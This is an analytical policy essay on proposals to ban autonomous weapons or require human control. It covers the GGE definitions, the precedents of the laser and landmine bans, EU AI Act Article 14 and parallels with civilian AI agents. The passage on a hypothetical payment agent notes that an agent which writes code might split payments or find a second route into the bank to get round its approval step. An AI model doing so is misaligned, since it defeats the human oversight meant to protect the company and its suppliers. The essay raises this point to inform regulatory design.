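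The United States took a similar position in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argued that the law of war binds people, not machines, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgments. It also argued that new restrictions could harm civilians by favouring existing "dumb" weapons over more precise ones. The United States and six allies had proposed draft articles that would let soldiers rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether soldiers acted lawfully would depend partly on how well they could expect the function to perform, what alternatives they had and how urgent the situation was.

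The US position had changed little by November 2026. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper in which the United States argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. It proposed five more years of talks on a non-binding instrument, which governments could adopt and update faster than a treaty. Russia and Israel also consider existing law sufficient (The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Anderson and Waxman had recommended informal standards as the more prudent course thirteen years earlier, but progress on those has been slow too.

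In the same working paper, the United States said that experience shows autonomy can reduce risks to civilians. The systems it names in the 2024 submission are mostly defences such as Phalanx and Patriot, which shoot down missiles and other projectiles. They are good evidence that a computer can beat a human gunner at that task, but we can infer much less from them about a weapon that has to recognise a surrendering soldier. Anderson and Waxman themselves treat contests between machines as the easy cases.

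People who trust existing law disagree about what it allows. In the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018), Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British Army argued that only a moral agent can judge whether civilian harm is excessive. Since machines are not moral agents, she concluded that the law already forbids unpredictable weapons that would replace human judgment, even if they produced better results than people. She therefore saw no need for a new ban. But a US lawyer might approve a weapon that McKendrick considers illegal, which is a good reason to write the rule down.

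According to The Straits Times, the Red Cross believes that humanitarian law doesn't sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. But new rules may add little. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the first five paragraphs of the draft prohibitions largely repeated existing law, and asked for stronger ones.

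Existing law also covers much of what civilian agents do. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a program sends the email, and the three factors in the US draft articles resemble the questions a court might ask about a careless company. But armies must review a weapon before they use it, whereas a company can usually release an agent without a comparable legal review. Existing law is therefore better at compensating people harmed by agents than at preventing the harm.

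### Driverless cars and "normal technology"

Anderson and Waxman themselves compared autonomous weapons with civilian machines. They expected people to hand more life-and-death tasks to driverless cars and surgical robots because these would prove safer than humans. A society that accepted such machines might then find it immoral *not* to use autonomous machines in war. They also warned that accepting the principle that a machine must never make a lethal decision would cause difficulties "far beyond weapons". In their view, people and machines should both be judged morally by how reliably they behave.

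The US submission gives the example of an air force system that takes control of an aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into the ground, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Under a rule that a human must always have the controls, some of those pilots would die. But the system does one thing for a few seconds, and everyone agrees that the aircraft should not crash. A general-purpose agent has many possible goals, and its user may not have stated them clearly.

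In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against restricting AI. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They contrast two policies. Non-proliferation limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences. Resilience means expecting the technology to spread and trying to limit the damage, for example by strengthening computer systems that attackers might target.

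They prefer resilience because they doubt that governments could enforce non-proliferation, and they fear that it would leave society dependent on a few companies, so a failure at one would affect everyone. They also think that many defences work better close to the harm. A model that drafts a marketing email can't detect whether someone will use it for a scam, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud when the message arrives.

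These arguments against a ban do not justify leaving agents unattended. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes, and they think companies will want these safeguards because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be useful. The break-in at Hugging Face casts doubt on whether that incentive is enough, because the agents belonged to another company, and a company's interest in a reliable product doesn't necessarily protect people who never bought it.

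Resilience also requires that society can recover from the failure. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that some researchers want to prioritise preventing unlikely disasters alongside current harms because nobody could learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe. This objection is strong for the superintelligent agents that worry Bengio and colleagues, but it has almost no force for an agent that fills in expense claims. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most agents and wrong about the most powerful ones.

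### An example with numbers

Suppose a chain of clinics renews a million repeat prescriptions a year. In this hypothetical, a pharmacist working alone gets the dose wrong in ten of every 10,000 renewals, and an agent working alone gets it wrong in four. The clinics could also have the agent propose a dose and a pharmacist approve or change it. The pharmacist then catches half of the agent's errors, but changes a correct dose to a wrong one in three of every 10,000 renewals.

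Let *a* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of those errors that the pharmacist catches, and *w* the rate at which she spoils a correct answer. The error rate with her approval is then:

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

The pharmacist alone makes 1,000 errors a year and the agent alone makes 400. Together they make about 500, because she misses 200 of the agent's errors and introduces 300 of her own. Compared with letting the agent work alone, forbidding it would cause 600 more errors a year, and requiring her approval would cause 100 more. On these figures, the opponents of a ban are right, and so are those who consider requiring human approval a mistake.

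These rates leave out rare failures that affect many patients at once. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent misread a unit of measurement. If the agent works alone, it gets 50,000 doses wrong before anyone notices, whereas a pharmacist who approves each renewal spots the pattern after 1,000 wrong doses have gone out. The table gives the expected errors per year, depending on how often such a fault occurs.

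| | Never | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent alone | 400 | 450 | 900 |
| Agent with approval | 500 | 501 | 510 |

Having the pharmacist check the agent becomes worthwhile once the fault occurs more often than about once in 490 years. A complete ban is harder to justify, because the agent alone does worse than the pharmacist alone only if the chance of the fault exceeds 1.2% a year. Even then, the clinics would do better to keep the agent and have the pharmacist check it.

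Ordinary testing can't show which column is right. If the fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without it. The clinics would need about 300 clean years to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%. Watching 300 chains of clinics for one year would provide the same evidence only if their failures were independent. If they all use the same model and install the same update, they will probably fail together, so a clean year at all 300 is little better as evidence than a clean year at one, and a failure would mean 15 million wrong doses.

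Arkin's comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers also overlooks failures that happen all at once. Soldiers usually panic a few at a time, but every copy of a weapon can share a flaw. Even if a weapon had a lower average error rate in trials, many copies could still fail on the same day, with terrible results.

Human approval can also fail when the person and the agent are prone to the same errors. If the pharmacist relies on the same incomplete medical record as the agent, she may catch none of its errors and add her own, raising the total to 700 in a normal year. The United States similarly argues in its submission on weapons that an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex exercises hardly any judgment. Requiring approval is useful only if the person has enough time and independent information to disagree.

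Expected numbers also leave out how errors are spread over time. A fault that causes 50,000 errors once a century adds an average of 500 a year, but hospitals could cope with 500 extra patients each year much more easily than with 50,000 in one month. Someone who accepts every figure in the table could therefore reasonably keep the human step even where the average slightly favours the agent alone.

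### Who answers for the remaining failures

Even if the agent is safer on average, with its rare failures counted, it will harm some patients whom a pharmacist would have treated correctly. A patient harmed this way will want to know who is responsible, and the clinics' lower overall error rate doesn't determine who that is.

Anderson and Waxman think critics of autonomous weapons put too much faith in criminal trials of individuals. They would hold each side in a war responsible for how it plans its operations and reviews its weapons, and would not give up a real reduction in deaths just to ensure that there is always a person to blame. Some individuals would still be liable, for instance for a grossly careless design. Arkin likewise insists that a human must always be ultimately responsible, and he lists candidates from scientists to soldiers.

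When many parties could be held responsible, each can more easily blame the next. *Warfare* suggests that the operator who switched the weapon on may at least be a better candidate for responsibility than the weapon. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the GGE, told Reuters in an interview published by ThePrint that supporters of new rules see them as a way to close gaps in accountability.

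Collective responsibility is easier to arrange for the clinics than for an army. The clinics can already be sued for carelessness and can insure against the damages, while the family of someone killed by a foreign army usually has no comparable court to go to. Anderson and Waxman's reply therefore works better for civilian agents than for the weapons they wrote about, provided the clinics could pay the claims after a faulty update.

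## The case for requiring human control instead of banning a category

A law can require a human to decide who gets killed, or where the money goes, by placing a duty on the people who use a machine instead of banning it. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer made the fullest case for this approach in 2020, when they compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with two earlier campaigns that had won bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. Both wanted binding law, and Sauer belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the groups that founded the campaign against autonomous weapons. But they thought it was copying its predecessors' strategy for a different kind of problem.

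### Two bans that succeeded

Rosert and Sauer chose the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines because diplomats often cited them as precedents, and because one succeeded inside the CCW and the other outside it. They examined how each campaign described the issue, whom it recruited or pressured, and which forum it used.

Over several decades, armed forces in about thirty countries took an interest in lasers, which can destroy a tank's sensors and its crew's eyes. Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue a ban in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the Red Cross held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. It relied more on expertise than on public shaming, and its message was simply that the injury is permanent and everyone can imagine being blind. In October 1995, the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before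 any army had brought them into regular use.

In the negotiations over blinding lasers, France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and the United Kingdom wanted to outlaw only weapons built to blind people permanently. Governments adopted the narrower ban. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) points out that an army may still use a laser for sighting even if it blinds someone by accident, and may use a laser to kill. She calls this distinction "morally bizarre", but it made clear to governments exactly what they were giving up.

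The campaign against landmines had a harder start, because armies considered mines legal, defensive and useful. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals and showed photographs of people who had lost limbs. They also pointed to unusable farmland and to studies that disputed the military value of mines. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, add that by the 1990s newer technology could guard a border or slow an advancing army better than mines, except possibly in Korea.

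In December 1997, governments led by Canada signed a treaty banning the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. They had negotiated it outside the CCW and without China, India or Russia. Twenty years later, according to Horowitz and Macdonald, the treaty had 162 parties, and the world's stockpiles had fallen from about 100 million mines to about 50 million.

In both the landmine and laser campaigns, people could recognise the weapon and the injury it caused, armies could manage without it, and influential governments wanted it banned. Rosert and Sauer admit that their method can't rank the components of a successful campaign or show which combination is enough. They think it does confirm that the components are necessary, but that seems too strong. Both finished campaigns succeeded, so the study has no failed one to compare them with, and the laser campaign succeeded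 with far less public pressure than the landmine campaign.

### Why autonomy is a different kind of target

Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) explains that nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. A drone that waits for an operator's command may look exactly like one that doesn't.

Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury. A missile causes the same wounds whether a soldier or a computer chose the target, so a photograph of the victim can't show what was wrong with the weapon. Horowitz and Macdonald thought in 2017 that the lack of known casualties made public support harder to build. There may be known casualties as the weapons spread, but doctors still won't be able to identify the victims by their wounds.

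Governments would also give up much more by banning autonomous weapons than by banning blinding lasers or landmines. Sauer describes blinding lasers as an exotic niche and considers landmines at least partly replaceable. Autonomous weapons could react faster, keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and let a single operator run dozens or hundreds of machines.

Finally, the campaign lacked a leading government. Rosert and Sauer noted that the 30 states in favour of a ban in 2020 were mostly from the Global South, while earlier leaders such as Norway and Canada had stayed fairly quiet. They cited a theory that a norm begins to spread quickly once about a third of all states support it, including influential ones. The 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November 2026 are about half of the UN's members, yet the talks are still stuck. They seem to lack the support of the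 major military powers, and more signatures from other countries can't replace it.

Crootof reached a similar conclusion five years before Rosert and Sauer. She was replying to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum that presented the laser ban as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. She combined her own historical analysis with one by Sean Watts to list twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Some concern the weapon, such as whether it is ineffective, familiar, indiscriminate or replaceable. Others concern the rule, such as whether its scope is clear and whether anyone can identify violations.

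In Crootof's view, only the engagement of civil society favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The other eleven features were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable. The weapons were already in use, had no close predecessor, and could work where a human would die or react too slowly. By her account, Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way that lasers could not, and concluded that this made a ban even more urgent, but an urgently needed ban can still have little chance of success.

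Crootof still wanted new law. She suggested that states may regulate what they refuse to prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons, and proposed a framework treaty with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. Requiring human control instead of banning a category of weapon makes it less important to define the category, but violations remain hard to detect. If inspectors can't tell whether a computer chose the target, they will also struggle to tell whether a soldier who approved it understood what he was approving.

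Landmines are also an awkward precedent for regulation. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) recommends learning from the CCW's 1996 landmine protocol, which restricted mines, instead of from the later ban. But campaigners pushed for the ban because they considered that protocol too weak. People who still want a full ban on autonomous weapons could reasonably hope that regulation would again be followed by prohibition.

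### Three recommendations and what became of them

Rosert and Sauer wanted the campaign to change its main argument, the rule it asked for and the way the CCW takes decisions.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer warned against relying on the claim that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers. Better technology might make that claim false. The claim also implies that a machine may kill any number of soldiers, provided it spares civilians. Rosert and Sauer proposed putting the dignity argument first, since it doesn't depend on how accurate the machines are, and they expected the public to respond more strongly to it.

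By 2026 the campaign had adopted the argument but had not clearly put it first. Stop Killer Robots lists "digital dehumanisation" among the issues on its website. But its director, Nicole van Rooijen, reacted to the November conference by warning that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", in a statement quoted by Løvold. Meanwhile, the United States was still disputing whether the weapons are inherently indiscriminate, the debate Rosert and Sauer had hoped to leave behind.

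The second recommendation was to write a duty of human control into the law of war, and it has had the most success. Sauer argues that the talks went wrong when diplomats tried to define a category of weapon before regulating it. He would have them decide which steps of an attack need a human, depending on the target and the surroundings. His example of light control is a frigate whose defences fire on their own at incoming missiles, for short periods and on the open sea. A tank gun in a city needs much more control, with every shot triggered by a person who knows the situation well enough to make an informed decision.

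The dignity argument helps explain why control should be strictest when the target is a person, since a missile has no dignity to violate. The duty to keep humans in control still needs interpretation. Horowitz and Macdonald objected that "meaningful human control" only moves the argument from defining an autonomous weapon to defining "meaningful". A frigate's captain and a tank's gunner can both be in control in Sauer's sense, but a treaty's drafters would have to explain why and cover the thousands of situations in between.

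The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons in its upper tier and applies this duty to others in its lower tier, where most missile defences would fall. Much of the upper tier restates the duty, because states that must keep control over the use of force may not use a weapon that nobody can control. Sauer accepts that a ban and a duty could amount to the same thing, though he thinks it matters which one the drafters start from. The Caribbean declaration goes further by prohibiting autonomous weapons designed to attack people. This is a categorical ban in the older sense, because no amount of monitoring would make such a weapon legal as long as it chose its own human targets.

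The campaign has moved in the same direction. Rosert and Sauer noticed that its 2019 treaty outline had begun to embrace a duty of control. Its members still want prohibitions, and Human Rights Watch has asked for stronger ones. Shortly before the November conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* that states would discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. The change of demand has therefore brought the campaign closer to a text, but there is no treaty yet.

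Rosert and Sauer's third recommendation, to challenge the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, has failed so far. They pointed out that the practice is a tradition and that the CCW could, in theory, vote by majority. They preferred to fight for this change rather than take the talks elsewhere, as the landmine campaign had done, because they thought the autonomous weapons campaign had too few supporters to leave. Løvold reports that Russia first blocked the agenda at the November conference and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so consensus is now part of the mandate.

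### Grading an AI agent by what its user does

None of these authors was writing about civilian software, but their main observation applies to it. A developer can give almost any program that uses an AI model more autonomy by changing its scaffold, and the result may look no different to an outsider. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar point without mentioning the weapons campaign. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and define five levels by the role left to the user. Their example is an agent that a user has asked to research and write a report:

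- As an *operator*, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or completes code.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences, while the agent does the planning and the work.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
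- As an *observer*, the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise change what the agent does.

Mitchell and colleagues also use five levels, but theirs depend on what the agent can do rather than how closely a user supervises it. An agent that writes new programs and asks its user before running each one belongs at the top of their scale because it creates and runs its own code. Feng and colleagues would probably place it at the approver level or lower. An agent that can only use a calculator, but does so all night without supervision, is highly autonomous on Feng and colleagues' scale and ranks lower on Mitchell and colleagues'. A law that forbade "fully autonomous agents" would therefore cover different products depending on which scale its drafters had in mind.

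Feng and colleagues propose certificates instead of a ban. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, an agent to assess and evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and setting, so a developer who connected the agent to a new database might have to renew it.

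To check an agent's autonomy level, evaluators would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reached a chosen threshold, it would count as level five. Otherwise they would give it more help in each round until it passed. The test tries to separate autonomy from ability, since even a capable agent should fail the first round if it always stops to wait for permission.

The level of autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money without help about as risky as one that needs a single approval first, if the user will simply approve. They also accept that level five may be justified, for instance in a closed test environment or where human intervention makes the result worse. The pharmacist who changes correct doses would be an example of the latter. A sensible duty of human control would therefore depend on what the agent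 can do and where it works, as Sauer's depends on the target and the surroundings.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written such a duty into law, but it does not apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

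Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for the police and border authorities. Other high-risk systems may act first if someone can supervise them properly. An agent at Feng and colleagues' observer level would probably still fall short, because its user can switch it off but can't override individual decisions.

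The duty also leaves out most agents. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on loans and running safety components of critical infrastructure. An agent that books hotels or writes code for a website would usually not be high-risk, however autonomous it is.

The overview also lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. The Act therefore has its own two tiers, a ban on some practices and duties for certain other uses, and neither tier depends on autonomy alone.

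Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed it in a regulation of 8 July 2026, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. High-risk systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The term "Agentic AI" appears in the same regulation only in a list of codes for the bodies that check whether AI systems comply.

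The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. European legislators did not need consent from Russia or the United States, but they still found it quicker to agree that humans must be in control than to work out what companies should do to ensure it.

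### Two rules for the same agent

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to handle its bills. The agent reads invoices, writes short programs to match them with deliveries, and pays suppliers from the company's bank account. Article 14 would probably not cover it, since paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. A legislator who wanted to restrict it could draft a categorical ban, using the top level on the scale of Mitchell and colleagues:

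> Nobody may develop, supply or use an AI agent that can write new code and run it.

Or the legislator could draft a control duty:

> Nobody may let an AI agent pay a new recipient, or pay any recipient more than €1,000 in a week, unless a named employee has checked the invoice and the delivery record and approved the payment. The employee must be free to refuse, and the company must be able to stop the agent at any time.

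Both drafts are hypothetical. The table compares what they would forbid.

| Situation | Categorical ban | Control duty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and runs a program to match invoices, in a sandbox with no access to the bank | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The agent writes and runs a program that prepares a €40,000 payment, and an employee checks and approves it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An agent that can use only its developers' functions pays €40,000 without asking anyone | Allowed | Forbidden |
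| A laboratory builds a code-writing agent and never connects it to a bank account | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An employee approves 300 large payments in ten minutes, from an agent that can't write code | Allowed | Forbidden, if anyone can prove it |

Under these drafts, the ban stops a harmless program in a sandbox and lets an unsupervised agent spend €40,000. The duty applies to the payment itself, which is what the wholesaler and its suppliers care about. It would also hold up better as technology changes. Just Security similarly criticizes the laser ban, arguing that a law denouncing a particular technology can become outdated when the facts behind it change, in that case the treatment of blindness.

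The ban still has two advantages. A regulator can enforce it before the agent has paid anyone, and only has to check whether the agent has a tool for running code. Under the duty, the regulator would have to study how the wholesaler's employees work, and would notice a suspicious pace, such as two seconds per payment, only if someone checked the records.

The other advantage is security. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent that can't write code has fewer ways around the approval step. An agent that can write code might split a €3,000 bill into four payments of €750, which is why the duty counts payments by the week. It might also find a second route into the banking system. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by having the bank hold every large payment until an employee confirms it, because the agent's programs can't rewrite the bank's software unless the agent breaks in. But many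 actions, such as deleting files or sending confidential emails, don't go through an outside institution that could hold them for confirmation.

A two-tier rule for agents could draw on both drafts by prohibiting agents that can change or bypass their own approval step or off-switch and applying the control duty to the rest. The wholesaler could then keep its code-writing agent if the agent couldn't change or bypass the approval step. A developer who couldn't show this would have to remove the agent's ability to run code or its access to the money.

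## Can a ban say what it forbids?

A ban needs a test that people can apply to a particular machine. Diplomats discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years before they agreed on even a provisional test. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition. Six months later 128 countries approved a text that contained one, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The countries call it a "working characterization", which leaves every government free to argue for a different definition in a treaty.

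Progress was slow partly because changing one word could determine whether the definition covered weapons that a government already owned. Critics of AI agents have hardly started to define what they would ban, and their clearest definition would cover software that many programmers use every day.

### Definitions based on who chooses the target

The US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapon systems in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The current definition is a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The Congressional Research Service points out that this definition depends mainly on what the operator does, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. Even a very advanced missile may fall outside it if an officer picked the target.

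The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Most homing missiles are in this category. But the two definitions use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* choose targets, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets that a person chose. A missile that could switch to a second ship when it loses track of the first might meet both definitions.

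The Pentagon could use a broad definition because its directive bans nothing. The directive, which Scharre (2023) of the think tank CNAS published with annotations, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and sets out how officials must review them. It exempts some supervised defences of ships and bases from the most senior review. A weapon's classification therefore determines how many people in the US must approve it, whereas under a ban it would determine whether the navy could keep the weapon at all.

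The Red Cross introduced the idea of critical functions at the first expert meeting in 2014, to separate the automated tasks in modern weapons that raise legal or ethical problems from the many that raise few, such as navigation and self-diagnosis. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that the Red Cross began with four functions, which were acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it reduced them to two by defining "select" to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Its 2026 definition covers weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention". Like the American definition, it includes missile defences such as Phalanx, which entered service in 1980.

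### Definitions that no existing weapon meets

Other governments set the threshold much higher. British military doctrine described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". To pass this test, a machine would have to grasp what its commander wanted and work out how to achieve it. Everything in service at the time counted as merely automated. British diplomats made a similar distinction in Geneva in 2018 when, by Sari's account, they suggested that Phalanx can detect a target that fits parameters set by its controller, but can't both detect and select one by its own reasoning. An American lawyer and a British one could therefore disagree about whether the same gun was autonomous.

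China submitted a list of five characteristics in April 2018:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started, which the paper calls "impossibility for termination";
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

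If a weapon needs all five characteristics, then any weapon with a working off-switch falls outside the definition. The fourth characteristic describes something the law of war already forbids. It is hard to imagine a general wanting such a weapon, since it might attack the general's own troops and nobody could call it off. China announced the same month that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its own definition such a ban would restrict China very little.

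*So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, refers to a distinction between "autonomous" weapons and merely "highly automated" ones. A government that insists on this distinction can endorse a ban on autonomous weapons and keep buying everything now on the market.

In 2022 the researchers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions of autonomous weapons from states and organisations such as NATO and the Red Cross. They found that the definitions focused on different aspects, and argued that this made it harder to agree on rules. They considered four aspects essential: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use. They then proposed a definition meant to be neutral about whether the weapons are acceptable. A weapon can meet this definition even if it cannot learn and a human supervises it.

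Taddeo and Blanchard's approach would include Phalanx in the definition and leave governments to decide separately whether to restrict it. That seems the right order, but governments expect the definition to set the scope of the rules, so they have a reason to fight over the definition before anyone has proposed a rule.

A government can also restore a high threshold by interpreting the word "select" narrowly. Sari explains that in NATO doctrine, target selection is a long process. Officers decide which kinds of target they may consider, locate candidates, test the intelligence, check that each target is lawful and rank the ones that remain. No weapon in service can do all of this on board. A government that read "select" in this sense could accept the American wording and still say it owned no autonomous weapons.

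### Words added in Geneva

The definition in the GGE's drafts changed in smaller steps. In 2019 the group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic. The "or" meant that a weapon needed autonomy in only one of the three functions. An August 2024 draft replaced "or" with "and", so a weapon had to perform all three, but the draft also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". That phrase, which might have included software that only recommends targets to officers, was gone by November.

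In May 2025 the chair removed the word "identify", arguing that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Other delegations replied that these are two separate phases and that the shorter wording might blur the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists two new versions of this part of the text from consecutive days that September, and "identify" was back in the text by December.

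Adding "identify" to "select and engage" makes the definition easier to avoid, because a weapon must then perform all three functions alone to qualify. An army can give a person a token part in one of them and argue that the weapon isn't covered. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari recommends returning to "select and engage", partly for this reason. The delegations had restored "identify" without settling what it meant, and Sari found at least five meanings in the talks, from detecting that an object is there to deciding that it is a lawful target.

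The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December describes weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It adds that a weapon still fits this description if an operator set the parameters of its targets. The draft also allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

Within three months, the GGE added an exclusion because some delegations worried that the wording would cover homing missiles and "fire-and-forget" missiles, which need no guidance after launch. By June 2026, the exclusion covered any weapon for which the people responsible for an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage. This works well for a missile fired at a particular ship, but "group of targets" could be read very broadly. If every enemy tank north of a river is a group, an officer could release a swarm of drones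 over a whole province and the drones would fall outside the definition.

States spent part of their last week debating where to put the word "specific". The chair suggested "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", because the chair's version might let a weapon pick individual targets from a broader category. South Korea and Spain thought the second "specific" added little.

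Ireland supported Brazil's objection, which neither version resolves. An officer may choose a particular convoy at noon, but the longer and farther the weapon flies, the less anyone can predict from that choice what it will hit. By evening the trucks may have left and a school bus may be in their place.

Shortly before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026, the chair put his reading of the paragraph on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he stressed that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterization, so it makes no difference what a weapon was designed for or mainly does. The group had rejected proposals to say otherwise. In his reading, a "specific group" is one that the people themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category and the weapon chooses within it, the weapon counts as autonomous.

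On this reading, the definition covers the drones over the province. That is a much better result than the wording alone would guarantee, but it depends on the chair's explanation. A government that dislikes the result can point out that the characterization is provisional. Türkiye did so at the same meeting, saying the paragraph was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings.

### The dispute over "lethal"

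The mandate of the talks covers *lethal* autonomous weapons. Taken literally, the word could exempt a gun that shoots down missiles, a drone that destroys an unmanned radar station, or a weapon that only injures people. The American directive avoids the problem by covering both lethal and non-lethal force.

A May 2025 draft defined "lethal" as having the capacity to cause death to a person. The chair deleted the definition in September as unnecessary. That month, Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box I* (2025) that a future treaty should drop the word, because lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it. The campaign has a point, since the same rifle can kill one person and wound another.

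The December 2025 compromise kept the word "lethal" but added that a weapon still meets the definition if someone uses it without killing anyone, for instance to damage objects. The addition removed most of the word's effect without forcing anyone to give it up.

The argument returned in September 2026, when South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force or causing death to a person" to the main sentence. Panama objected that the term has no basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. New Zealand warned that the text would then also need an explanation that "lethal" describes what a weapon can do, regardless of what happens in a particular attack. The chair's recorded reading supports New Zealand's point, since he applies "is capable of" to the manner of engagement as well. A weapon that can kill therefore meets the definition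 even when it hits only equipment.

### Three weapons under three definitions

Three weapons show how much a ban's scope depends on its wording. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships from missiles, searches, tracks and fires on its own once the crew switches it on. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air defences, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. With a terminal-guidance drone, the operator marks a vehicle on a video screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link.

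The table applies the American directive, China's five characteristics and the GGE's characterization as the chair explained it. The classifications are inferences from the wording.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | China, 2018 | GGE, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Inside | Outside: the crew can switch it off | Inside |
| Harpy | Inside | Outside: it attacks only radars that match its library | Inside |
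| Drone with terminal guidance | Outside: semi-autonomous | Outside: a person chose the target | Outside: a person chose the specific vehicle |

The American and GGE definitions classify all three weapons the same way, which is encouraging after twelve years. None of the three meets China's definition, and none would meet the British test of whether a weapon understands intent.

The first and last rows also show why few governments would ban everything inside the GGE's characterization. It depends on who chose the target, which is a sensible test of autonomy but a poor measure of how much harm a weapon does. As a result, it includes a gun that mostly shoots at missiles over open water but leaves out a drone that may kill everyone in a vehicle.

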